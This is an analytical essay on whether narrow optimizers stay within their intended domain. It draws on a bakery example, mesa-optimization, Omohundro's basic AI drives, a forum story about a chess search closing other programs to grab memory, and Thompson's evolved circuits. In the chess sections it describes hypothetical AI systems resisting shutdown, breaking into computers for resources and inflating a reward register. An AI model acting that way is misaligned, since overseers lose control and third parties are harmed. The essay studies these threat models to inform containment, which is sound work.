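# Does a task's boundary belong to the optimizer or to its environment?

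## What it means for an optimizer to stay in its domain

An optimizer is a process that generates candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and keeps or reinforces those that score well. Examples include evolution by natural selection, a planning program that compares sequences of moves, and a trained model that evaluates several actions before taking one. People usually build an optimizer for a single task, such as playing chess or tuning an engine, and expect it to stay within that task. This expectation is so ordinary that designers seldom write down what it rests on. It might rest on how the optimizer searches, on the environment it runs in, or only on the designer's possibly incomplete understanding of that environment.

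Several proposals for safer artificial intelligence depend on the expectation that an optimizer will stay in its domain. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes Microsoft AI's plan to build very capable systems that "tend towards the domain specific", with medical diagnosis as the leading example. He argues that such systems pose less severe problems of containment (securing and controlling a system) and alignment (making it care enough about people not to harm them). Bengio and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They suggest that training a system on limited data for one task, and limiting its possible actions to that task's domain, might make loss of control unlikely enough to operate the system safely. They think some risk would remain, and they add that several narrow systems could collude.

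A guarantee by design would be a stronger claim. It would be an assurance, made before deployment and based only on how the system is built, that the system will stay in its intended domain, the part of the world its designer means it to use and affect. Suleyman comes close to such a guarantee when he describes an AI "that won't, that can't open a Pandora's Box", but elsewhere in the same essay he only hopes that specialization will avoid some of the risks.

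### The parts of an optimization

Suppose a bakery connects a tuning program to one of its ovens. The program proposes a setting, which consists of a baking time, an oven temperature and an amount of steam. The oven bakes a loaf at that setting, and a camera grades the crust from 0 to 1. After a few hundred loaves the program keeps the setting with the best grade.

The program is the optimizer. Each setting is a candidate, and the settings that the control panel accepts make up the search space. The oven, the dough and the camera form the substrate, the system on which candidates run and receive their scores. The specification is the designer's model of the substrate, with a list of the variables assumed to matter, such as time, heat, steam and perhaps the flour. "Specification" often has another sense in AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025),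 an international research agenda, uses it for a definition of the behaviour people want from a system. The distinction matters because a proof that a system will behave as desired holds only for the substrate that the designer's model describes.

A channel is any causal path between a candidate and its surroundings, whether or not the specification lists it. The bakery's specification omits several. The kitchen air warms the dough while it waits, exhaust from the oven reaches a cupboard where tomorrow's dough is rising, and the heating element shares an electrical circuit with the refrigerators.

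Unlisted channels can cause two kinds of problem. The first is reliance, where a candidate's score depends on a channel that the specification omits, as when a setting gives a good crust only in a cool kitchen. The second is an outside effect, where a candidate changes something beyond the intended domain, whether or not its score depends on that change. For example, a setting might give a perfect crust but ruin the dough in the cupboard. Either problem can occur alone, but they can also combine. If long bakes warm the kitchen, and a warm kitchen improves the next loaf, then a program that tries the same setting several times in a row will find that long bakes score well, and its search will favour warming the kitchen even though nobody wrote that into the score.

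### Three readings of the promise

"It stays in its domain" can mean at least three things. On the permitted-output reading, it means that everything the optimizer emits is of an allowed type. Such claims are common in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several: that a system cannot send commands directly to industrial equipment, that it can run only approved tools in an isolated environment, and that it handles only certain kinds of input and output. The paper calls these control-based claims because they depend on external or architectural choices, and separates them from intrinsic claims about what the model itself is unable or unwilling to do. The permitted-output reading is attractive because people can often verify it by inspection. For example, anyone can check that the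 bakery program emits only three numbers, though three numbers of the right type can still overheat the cupboard.

On the causal reading, which is much stricter, an optimizer stays in its domain if no candidate's score relies on an unlisted channel and no candidate affects anything outside the domain. Establishing this requires knowledge of the substrate, because inspecting the interface is not enough. But the worry arose because the designer's knowledge of the substrate was incomplete.

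On the planning reading, a system stays in its domain if its plans include nothing outside that domain. This reading suits optimizers that have plans, such as a chess program whose internal states represent only boards and moves. The bakery program only stores settings and grades, so it trivially meets this standard. A system that meets it can still fail the causal reading, since a plan concerned only with the loaf can spoil tomorrow's dough. Nor is a system necessarily harmful if its plans extend outside the domain, because a more sophisticated program might represent the cupboard in order to keep it cool. The readings diverge in much the same way in the old dispute over whether a chess program with unlimited computing power would ever do anything except choose moves.

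### Reliance, defined

Reliance is the easiest of these ideas to make exact. Candidate x has score J(x, s, u), where s stands for the variables that the specification lists and u for those it omits. With s fixed, x is free of reliance over a range U if its score does not change as u varies within U, that is, if J(x, s, u) = J(x, s, u′) for every u and u′ in U.

Every physical candidate relies on something outside its specification if the range of conditions is wide enough, since no oven setting bakes a good loaf during a flood. If the range contains only one value, no candidate does, because nothing varies. A claim that a design depends on nothing outside its specification therefore means little until someone states the range.

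The omitted variable can matter a lot. Suppose it is the kitchen's temperature, which is 31 °C in the early morning and 43 °C on a summer afternoon with every oven lit. Setting A scores 0.80 at any temperature. Setting B scores 0.95 at 31 °C and 0.60 at 43 °C. The program always keeps the setting with the highest mean score.

| Test conditions | Mean score of A | Mean score of B | Setting kept |
|---|---|---|---|
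| 31 °C only | 0.80 | 0.95 | B |
| 31 °C and 43 °C, equally often | 0.80 | 0.775 | A |
| Either test, with a control panel that cannot express B | 0.80 | none | A |

The program chooses settings by the same rule in every row. A wider test removes the reliant setting in the second row, and a smaller search space removes it in the third. But a wider test is not always enough, because B wins again whenever more than four sevenths of the test loaves bake at 31 °C. With 60% of the loaves at that temperature, its mean score is 0.81. Changing the rule can also reverse that result, since B drops to 0.60 if the program ranks settings by their worst score, and A then wins whatever the split.

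Engineers have long studied this problem as robust optimization. *Reliability-Based Robust Design Optimization Method for Engineering Systems with Uncertainty Quantification* (2022) describes a robust design as one with little or no sensitivity to uncertain inputs, which is close to freedom from reliance. *Rapid Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Under Parametric and Turbulence Model Uncertainty* (2021) treats the designer's choices and the system's uncertain features as separate sets of variables, and its objective combines the expected result with its variance. If we apply such an objective to the 60 to 40 test, where B's variance is 0.0294 and A's is zero, A wins again when the penalty is about 0.34 or more per unit of variance.

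But a designer who enters kitchen temperature as an uncertain variable has already moved it from u onto the list. Formal robustness methods protect against variation that somebody has named. Testing in several different kitchens gives some protection against the rest, because it varies many things at once without anyone naming them. Experimenters who have evolved circuits on real hardware face the same choice of how many chips and conditions to test on. None of this addresses outside effects. Setting A may be wrecking the cupboard at every temperature, and only a thermometer in the cupboard would reveal it.

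### Search inside a system, or a system as a whole

There is a clear boundary between the bakery program and the oven. Researchers who have tried to define optimization in general disagree about whether such a boundary always exists, and their definitions draw the boundary of a domain in different places.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its algorithm rather than its outward behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. On this account, the boundary of an optimizer's domain lies inside the system, in what it searches over and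 what its objective is about, and an engineer would look for it by examining the program's internals.

That becomes harder when one search produces another. Training a neural network is a search over the network's parameters, and the trained network may itself run a search. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer. They warn that safety properties of the base optimizer may not carry over to the mesa-optimizer, whose objective may differ from the one used in training. They imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in those mazes, and the two objectives lead to different behaviour only when the doors are blue. In the terms used above, colour is an omitted variable, and training included only one value of it.

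One remedy they consider is to keep training tasks narrow, and they support it with a toy model. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has P bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still under consideration. It can spend f(x) of them on finding a network that does x bits of searching for itself each time it runs, and must spread the remainder over the N situations. Each situation then receives

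(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this sum largest. As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so varied environments favour networks that search. At the margin, one more bit of run-time search is worth having as long as it costs training fewer than N bits to find. With N small, training has less to gain by producing a searcher at all.

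This is only a tendency, and the same paper gives a reason it may not hold. Listing every turn through one long maze may take more code than a general method for solving mazes, so training biased toward short programs could produce a general maze-solver from a single maze. Even if the boundary belongs to the optimizer, then, the training environment does much to set it, but a narrow environment does not reliably produce a narrow boundary.

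In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system without a separate optimizer. It is a whole physical system that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it along the way. One of his examples is a program that estimates the square root of two by repeated small corrections. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later corrections bring it back. Builders in a sealed site with materials and a blueprint form another such system, since they will replace a wall that an intruder removes overnight. The bottle cap fails this test too, but for a different reason, which is that a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return. A growing tree passes, although it has no separate part that optimizes the rest. Hubinger and colleagues,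 by contrast, treat plants as products of evolution's search that do no searching themselves. A program that finds a minimum by algebra in a single step doesn't fit either definition well, because it compares no candidates and has no intermediate steps that someone could disturb.

Flint insists that the configurations be physical. Even when a computer is minimizing a mathematical function, he defines the configuration space as the arrangements of the computer's atoms, and warns against using the function's domain instead. A search space written in code therefore cannot by itself mark where the system ends. The boundary depends instead on where an analyst draws the line around the whole system and on which disturbances the system can absorb.

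Robustness in Flint's sense also differs from the engineers' kind in a way that matters for containment, because a system can become more robust by acting on more of its surroundings. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley unless a barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together are more robust than the ball alone. Similarly, a bakery could make its bread insensitive to the weather by insulating the dough or by letting the program open the shop's windows. Both would remove the reliance on the weather, but opening the windows would do so through an effect outside the program's domain.

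*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a reply to the work on mesa-optimizers, splits the concept of optimization into selection and control. A selection process can try any element of its search space and get feedback on each, and only its final choice matters. A control process, such as the guidance of a heat-seeking missile, gets one path through the world, and each decision changes what is possible afterwards. A chess program does both, since it controls the course of a real game by selecting among imagined ones. Demski compares the distinction to that between a map and the territory. A search can choose well only within its model, while a controller's success depends on real consequences. He gives no formal definition, says he is still somewhat confused, and suspects that the two terms describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system.

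Selection and control are both useful here as ways of analysing a system. Someone who analyses the bakery program as selection will look for the boundary in the list of options, which they can read directly. If they analyse it as control, the boundary depends on what would have happened otherwise, and they have to choose the comparison. The permitted-output and planning readings draw on the first kind of analysis, and the causal reading draws on the second. The bakery also shows a limit to the idea that only a selection process's final choice matters. That idea fits a search within a simulation, but when each trial bakes a real loaf, a setting that the program later rejects has already heated the cupboard.

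### Optimizer, environment, or the relation between them

One possible answer is that the boundary belongs to the optimizer, in which case it should stay the same when the optimizer enters new surroundings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) leans towards this answer. It analyses AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, and describes systems that lack some of these properties, such as one for protein folding, as easy to control. It also acknowledges that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

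Another answer is that the boundary belongs to the environment. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of AI in policing, attributes the safety of narrow tools in significant part to the conditions under which people build them, such as bounded tasks, defined data and measurable outputs. If so, replacing the optimizer should leave the boundary roughly where it was, and changing the conditions should move it. Anyone who gives this answer has to say which conditions they mean, because a tool may run under different conditions from those it was built under.

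The remaining answer is that the boundary belongs to the relation between the optimizer and its environment, so describing either one alone would not determine it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends a similar view about agency. It argues that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a frame of reference, which includes a line between inside and outside and a choice of causal variables, and that these commitments are arbitrary. Applied to domains, this would make "inside the domain" relative to the designer's list. A weaker version seems easier to accept. On this version, the boundary depends jointly on what the optimizer can propose and what the substrate lets through, but it is still physical, since tomorrow's dough is spoiled under any choice of variables.

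The bakery example can't settle which of these answers is right. Removing B from the control panel changed the optimizer's options, and adding the hot afternoon changed its environment. Either change was enough to stop the reliance, and once B was gone the afternoon test made no difference. The numbers are also invented, and whoever invents them decides how B behaves in the heat. Evidence has to come from cases in which someone held the optimizer fixed and changed its environment, or did the reverse, and recorded what happened to the boundary.

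## A chess program with unlimited computing power

Chess suits this question because its rules completely describe the intended domain. They fix the pieces, the legal moves and the results that end a game, and a chess program never needs to propose anything but a legal move. If any optimizer stays in its domain because of how it is built, a chess program should be the easiest example.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) used chess to argue the opposite. He claimed that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He later explained in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) that he picked chess because the goal is simple to understand and seems harmless. He thinks the same logic applies to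 almost any simple goal.

### From winning games to seeking resources

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a robot with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number that rises with every game the robot wins against a good player. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so staying plugged in becomes a subgoal. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro calls such subgoals drives, meaning tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Nothing in this utility function contradicts them, because it covers only chess.

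A robot of this kind chooses, from its available actions, the action a with the highest expected utility,

Σ P(o | a) U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P is the robot's estimate of how likely each outcome is after a, and U is the utility function. Suppose the robot wins nine games a day and its owner plans to unplug it tonight. Letting the owner do so yields no further wins. An action with a 5% chance of keeping the robot running for another 100 days yields 45 wins on average. If trying costs nothing, any chance of success is enough.

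This result depends on the utility function, the available actions and the robot's predictions, and an ordinary chess program differs from the robot in all three. Quanta Magazine (2018) describes the objective of AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, as plus one for a win, zero for a draw and minus one for a loss. If each game is scored separately, a program gains nothing by playing more games, and much of the reason for resisting the off switch disappears. It would still have a reason to acquire computing power, since deeper searches win more games. But the program can only make legal moves and predict chess positions, so it can't acquire a computer or estimate what would follow if it did.

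Omohundro's logic applies within the chess game. A program that looks several moves ahead guards its king because checkmate ends any chance of winning, and it captures pieces because extra pieces help it win. These are self-protection and resource acquisition, and both stay on the board because the program can only choose chess moves.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, a March 2008 lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. The definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Because it includes actions in the world, the robot's options extend beyond the board from the start. Omohundro also makes the more contentious claim that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will converge, through learning and self-improvement, on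 a single architecture with these drives.

He supports this with a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste energy. He argues that a self-improving system would remove such flaws from itself. Critics in an online debate among AI safety researchers have pointed out that the theorem requires very little. Any fixed pattern of behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches, maximizes the utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the behaviour takes action a after the history so far, h, and 0 otherwise.

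The theorem therefore implies the drives only if we also assume that the system's preferences are about future outcomes. Defenders of the argument have since replied that training gives AI systems such preferences, because developers reward them for results. Developers reward chess programs for results too, but those results are wins and draws on a board, so the reply doesn't settle whether the drives would extend to anything outside the board.

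### "Impossible by definition"

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, December 2018) argues that they cannot. The post is unsigned and comes from a research project at Utrecht University. Its author is probably Jan Broersen, who works on logics of action and responsibility and is listed first in the project's *Project members*.

The Utrecht author begins with a point he calls secondary, that present AI programs have no goals of their own because people define both the search space and the algorithm that searches it. The goal of winning belongs to the designers. He thinks this holds whether the algorithm uses symbolic rules, neural networks or evolutionary techniques. But he is willing to adopt the intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had beliefs and goals because the description is useful.

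That concession doesn't affect his main argument, which is that a chess program's goals have meaning only relative to the search space in which its designers defined them. A tactic such as stealing computers isn't in that space, so the goals don't apply to it. More computing power lets the program examine more of the space but doesn't add anything to it. He concludes that stepping outside the space is "impossible by definition".

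He also anticipates the objection that designers might extend the search space to include tactics that aren't part of chess. He replies that this begs the question. If someone teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent.

Omohundro and the post therefore disagree less than the post's tone suggests. Both expect trouble from a chess-playing system that can act in the world and plan about it, but they disagree about whether enough computing power would turn an ordinary chess program into such a system. Omohundro treats restrictions as obstacles. If designers deny a system access to its own machine code, it will look for a way around, and if they give it an aversion to changing itself, it may build a proxy to do the forbidden computation. But a restriction is an obstacle only to a system that already has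 a plan it blocks. A search through chess positions contains no plans about machine code, so making the search more powerful would not lead it to try to get around that restriction. This fits how chess programs behave when someone swaps the pieces on the table in the middle of a game. Even a program that plans brilliantly on its internal board will do nothing to stop them.

Taking "unlimited computing power" literally also helps the Utrecht author. Chess is finite, because the rules end any game that goes on too long without a capture or a pawn move. A program could in principle score every finished game and work backwards, giving each earlier position p the value

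V(p) = max [−V(p′)],

where the maximum runs over the legal moves and p′ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other. Once this calculation is complete, no extra memory or processor can improve a single move. Omohundro makes the drive for resources conditional on resources helping the system to play better chess, and here the condition is false. Any pressure to acquire them falls on programs with limited computing power, which includes every real one.

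The wording of a goal also matters. In one of Omohundro's examples, a chess robot counts its wins in a register in its memory. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it could increase the number without playing. Omohundro recommends stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. This removes the shortcut but gives the robot a goal that extends beyond the board. An ordinary chess search avoids both problems in its planning because it assigns values only to chess positions.

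The Utrecht argument succeeds on the permitted-output and planning readings, since the program emits and plans only legal moves, but it doesn't establish the causal reading. Two programs could choose the same move in every position while one uses a thousand times as much memory as the other. They are the same player by the definitions of chess, but they have very different effects on a computer that other people are using, and no definition of the search space can capture that difference.

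### Logical chess and real-world chess

Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, provides terms for this gap in *Logical game*. Logical chess is a thought experiment in which the universe consists of the board and two players, and the rules of the game are unalterable laws of physics. The players are "Cartesian", meaning that they think outside the world of the game. In real-world chess, a player can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the pieces when the opponent isn't looking. Yudkowsky calls real-world chess a rich domain and logical chess a narrow one.

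In this vocabulary, a domain is rich if its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to find all the best ones, and if people don't know enough about its workings to rule out events with certainty. Logical chess arguably meets the first condition, since nobody can examine all its games, but it fails the second because its rules exclude whatever they don't allow. On this view, real-world tic-tac-toe is richer than logical Go, although a child can master tic-tac-toe. Richness therefore depends more on what surrounds a game than on how difficult the game is. Yudkowsky has to imagine logical tic-tac-toe to give an indisputable example of a narrow domain, because physical things are always interacting, and even a pebble thrown on Earth pulls slightly on the Moon.

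The Utrecht argument is sound for logical chess. But a program running on a computer plays real-world chess, where a legal move can have consequences through at least two channels that the rules don't cover.

A chess program can come to rely on its opponent's state of mind. Suppose a program learns from its results against people at a chess club. Moves that confuse tired players will win games, so training will reinforce those moves, even though the program proposes only legal moves and has no representation of tiredness. This is reliance in the sense defined earlier, because the moves score well only while the opponents are tired. It can happen without the program seeking resources or being unusually intelligent. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so it had no tired people to learn from. The same learning program would therefore develop different habits against different opponents.

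The other channel is the computer. Thinking uses no resources in logical chess, because the players are outside the universe. But a real search uses memory and processor time and gives off heat, all before the program chooses a move.

Chess is also unusual because designers can write down all its rules. Participants in the online debate contrasted it with the task of maximizing the amount of diamond in the physical universe. Nobody can write down a full set of rules for that task, so a machine would have to learn its own model of the world, and its designers would no longer decide what the model could represent. A route planner is closer to the chess program, because it searches a map supplied by people. The Utrecht argument is persuasive for planners with a fixed model, but weaker for systems that learn their own.

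### How a tree search might close other programs

The same debate produced a detailed story about how a program that considers only legal moves could shut down other software. It began with a sceptic's complaint about Omohundro's example. Chess and Go programs had become superhuman and found plans that people could not, yet nobody had seen one shut down other programs on the same computer to free up resources and play better. The sceptic wrote that a theory didn't sound very useful if it couldn't explain this.

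One participant replied that the behaviour might take longer to appear than anyone had let the programs run. The sceptic asked whether this applied to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s. The participant thought not because, as they understood it, Deep Blue didn't learn. Another reply was that it depends on the kind of optimizer, since a tree search would never hit upon killing other processes but a chess program produced by evolution might.

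A tree search starts from the current position, adds the position each legal move leads to, and repeats this from each new position. The memory it needs grows very quickly. If every position allows 35 moves, looking four moves ahead produces about 1.5 million positions, and looking six ahead produces about 1.8 billion. At 100 bytes each, the first set takes up 150 megabytes and the second 184 gigabytes.

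The story's author started from this growth. When a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may close a program to free some. The author had seen Linux machines close other programs and leave the one that caused the shortage running. A tree search that fills the memory might therefore keep running while other programs are closed, and it could then use the memory they had occupied.

AlphaZero combines its search with a learned neural network that estimates how good positions are and so influences which moves the search explores. Suppose the network comes to favour wide searches early in the game. The tree fills the memory, other programs close, and the search examines later positions more thoroughly than it otherwise could. If this wins more games, training will reinforce the early widening. The network does not need to represent other processes, because it can respond to a position's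 complexity, which indirectly indicates how much memory the search has used. Like the bakery program that came to favour warming the kitchen, the search would both cause an outside effect and rely on it.

The story needs several things to be true at once.

| Condition | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The search has no effective memory limit | The tree stops growing before the computer runs out |
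| Other programs hold a useful amount of memory | Closing them makes little difference |
| The operating system spares the chess program | The chess program crashes |
| The search can use the freed memory | Later evaluations do not improve |
| The network influences how widely the search expands, and training detects the benefit | Training has no habit to reinforce |
| The closed programs restart before later games | Every later game has the extra memory, whatever the network does |

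A memory limit could be missing for ordinary reasons. The story's author suggested that a programmer might forget to set one, set the wrong one for the machine, or limit the depth of the tree instead of the number of positions. The fifth condition is harder to meet, as the author admitted. Depending on how AlphaZero expands its tree and passes results back through it, the network might be unable to distinguish the benefit of searching widely first from random error in its estimates. The author expected the effect in related designs where the network directly controls the expansion.

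The story doesn't address a difficulty with self-play. When one network plays both sides on the same computer, the freed memory can help both players, in which case it doesn't clearly raise either one's share of wins. More accurate evaluations also aren't necessarily higher, since a better search of a losing position will show that it is losing. The habit spreads only if the extra memory helps the side that caused the shortage find better moves, or if training rewards the habit in some other way.

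### The memory cap, and the odds

The sceptic answered that the story depended on implementation details and was an example of what programmers call a leaky abstraction. An abstraction is a simplified description that lets people ignore the details beneath it, and it leaks when those details affect the result anyway. Here "tree search" is the abstraction, and the operating system's handling of memory is the leak. The sceptic argued that a programmer who relied on a theorem about goal-directed systems would probably never think about memory, and that one who did think about it could prevent the problem without any theorem, by capping the program's memory or changing how the network controls the search. Another participant concluded instead that people should be slow to call a powerful process safe just because it doesn't resemble their picture of a dangerous one.

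The sceptic is right about the remedy. But a cap would be pointless if leaving the domain were impossible by definition, so defending chess programs this way means giving up the Utrecht argument on its causal reading. Either suggested repair would prevent the outcome in the story, but a cap that the operating system enforces changes the substrate, which is part of the environment, while a change to the network's control over the search changes the optimizer.

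A cap closes only the channel that someone has thought of, and processor time is another channel. If two chess programs play each other on a computer with a single processor, a program that keeps searching during its opponent's turn will slow the opponent down. This happens without a memory shortage or any learning, even though the program considers only legal moves. A tester who notices that the programs share a processor can prevent this by giving each program its own.

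None of this makes the memory story likely. Suppose early widening closes other programs in 5% of games, and the extra memory then raises the chance of winning by 4 percentage points. The average gain is 0.2 points per game. If searching widely so early also lowers the chance of winning by 0.1 points in every game, the net gain is only 0.1 points, and telling it apart from luck would take about two million games with each strategy, assuming wins and losses are about equally common. A program that learns by self-play could play that many, but most ordinary improvements in its chess would be easier to find. If early widening lowered the chance of winning by 0.3 points instead, the program would win less often overall, and training would work against the habit.

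Another forum participant doubted that further training would ever lead a Go program outside its game. They expected that AlphaZero could far surpass every human player without breaking into the physical world for more computing power. With enough computation, it might stumble on a sequence of moves that crashed the program, but crashes would probably come long before any escape, and the threshold for either might be too high to matter. The order matters because a crash usually brings a program no reward, so training would not build on it. The exception is a contest in which the opponent's crash counts as a win, as it did for an evolved tic-tac-toe program that the person who told the memory story cited as a precedent. The doubter thought the important variable was how bounded the task is, and left open how far designers could loosen those bounds before a system stopped attending only to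 the task.

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, reject the larger transformation that Omohundro predicts. In their account, an agent can acquire new beliefs by learning, but it must derive new desires from ones it already has or get them from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. To act in many different contexts, a machine needs desires that can direct its behaviour across them, which they call productive desires. They argue that it cannot derive these from desires that apply to only one context, so a game-playing system such as AlphaZero could not become a general agent through self-improvement alone.

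If Jebari and Lundborg are right, Omohundro's convergence thesis fails for chess programs, however much computing power they have. Much depends on whether training counts as an outside influence, since it selects among possible networks somewhat as natural selection does among organisms. But a training environment that contains only chess positions gives little basis for selecting anything beyond the ability to play chess, so the conclusion seems plausible for AlphaZero. It is less reassuring for language-model agents, whose training covers much of the world outside any one task. Jebari and Lundborg acknowledge that they examine only one of several routes to superintelligent AI.

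Their argument doesn't rule out the memory story, which requires no new desires, only a habit that happens to win games and a computer that lets the habit affect other programs. Nobody in the debate reported a chess or Go program that had acquired such a habit. The lack of reports is weak evidence about what tree search can do, because programmers often give these programs a fixed amount of memory, which keeps such a habit from helping them win. A direct test would train the same program twice on a shared computer, once with a memory cap and once without, restart any closed programs before each game, and compare how widely the two networks learned to search.

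## Circuits evolved on real hardware

Electronics has recorded cases of designs that came to depend on the hardware running them, while nobody in the chess debate could point to a program that had done so. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex designed circuits with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate designs, score each one, and breed the next generation from the better scorers with some random changes. They scored every candidate on a physical chip instead of in a simulation, a method called intrinsic hardware evolution. The search space is the set of possible switch settings, which someone fixed beforehand, but the substrate is a physical object that warms up, carries stray charge and sits next to other equipment.

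### A tone discriminator without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading new bits into its memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, combines some of them with a simple logic function, and passes signals on. Eighteen bits configure each cell, so 1,800 bits configure the whole corner. No setting can damage the chip, because its internal connections carry signals in only one direction. Thompson could therefore let the evolutionary algorithm try any of the 2¹⁸⁰⁰ settings (roughly 10⁵⁴²) without checking them first.

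The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither. The waves' periods are about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds a signal takes to cross a cell. He reports that many people thought the task impossible under these conditions.

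The algorithm started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. To score a string, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order. An integrator, which adds up voltage over time, gave a reading iₜ for each burst t. The score was proportional to

| k₁ Σ iₜ (over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (over the 10 kHz bursts) |,

which is large when the average output voltage differs between the tones. Because of the absolute value, either tone could have the high output. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The other 49 places went to offspring of parents that the program picked with a bias towards high rank, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes each.

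The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected for the integrator's slightly different responses to the two frequencies. When both constants were 1, this difference gave a small score to any circuit that merely joined its input to its output, and the search never got past such circuits. Thompson chose constants that gave them zero. The first troublesome channel in this experiment therefore ran through the measuring apparatus, and he could close it because the search had visibly stalled there. He also had to score the actual output voltage, because earlier versions of the test that recorded only whether it was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1 had failed.

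Nothing in the first generation could do the task. By generation 650 the output stayed mostly high for the low tone, but for the high tone it still copied the input. By generation 2,550 the circuit was producing waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100, and the output did not visibly change over the next thousand generations. The run took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent on about 250,000 five-second tests.

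### Digital logic as a design rule

The transistors in a digital chip are analogue devices, whose voltages vary continuously and take time to settle. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, explain how designers can nevertheless treat them as switches. Designers arrange a circuit so that each transistor settles fully on or fully off before its output can influence the rest of the system, usually by synchronising all the parts to a shared clock. The digital description is accurate because designers follow these rules, and it would not be accurate if the same transistors were connected arbitrarily.

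One of these rules restricts feedback loops, in which a gate's output travels back to its own input. In a conventional digital design, such a loop may act only at moments set by a clock. Thompson removed the clock, put no limit on loops, and scored circuits only on their output voltage, so selection did not penalise circuits for breaking the rule. The final circuit is full of loops. Thompson describes it as a continuous-time system made of small groups of transistors, in which the gates "are not being used to 'do' logic".

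Thompson wanted this result. Human designers break a system into parts and limit how the parts interact, because nobody can work with equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Evolution doesn't need these limits, because selection depends only on how the whole circuit behaves. Thompson thinks a human designer would have needed considerably more silicon for the same task, though he concedes that a genius might prove him wrong.

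Some specifications do hold. Conventional digital chips stay within the digital model well enough for everyday computing because engineers restrict which circuits they build and when the parts may act. Thompson deliberately lifted both restrictions.

### Disconnected cells, temperature and position

Thompson traced every path through wires and cells that could lead to the output and found that only about half the cells in the corner were on one. He then wrote a program that froze cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each freeze that did not lower the score. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of them affected its behaviour even though they had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of these at the top left produced stray pulses or a short delay. Freezing another at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, although the output of that cell's logic function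 was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

Some of these influences were too weak for his automatic test to detect. Freezing certain cells in the top-left corner one at a time had no measurable effect on the score, but freezing all of them clearly lowered it. He ended up watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change. A tester who examines omitted channels one by one could miss a dependence in the same way.

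The circuit also relied on temperature. During evolution the chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C. At 31.2 °C the output was a steady 0 volts for any input below 1.6 kHz and a steady 5 volts for any above 4.5 kHz, which left a wide margin around both tones. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the high tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the low tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. By the definition of reliance given earlier, the circuit did not rely on temperature over the range from about 26 to 36 °C, but it did over the range from 23.5 to 43 °C. Thompson did not consider this a fault, because the circuit could keep time only through physical properties that change with heat, and it was never tested outside the narrower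 range during evolution.

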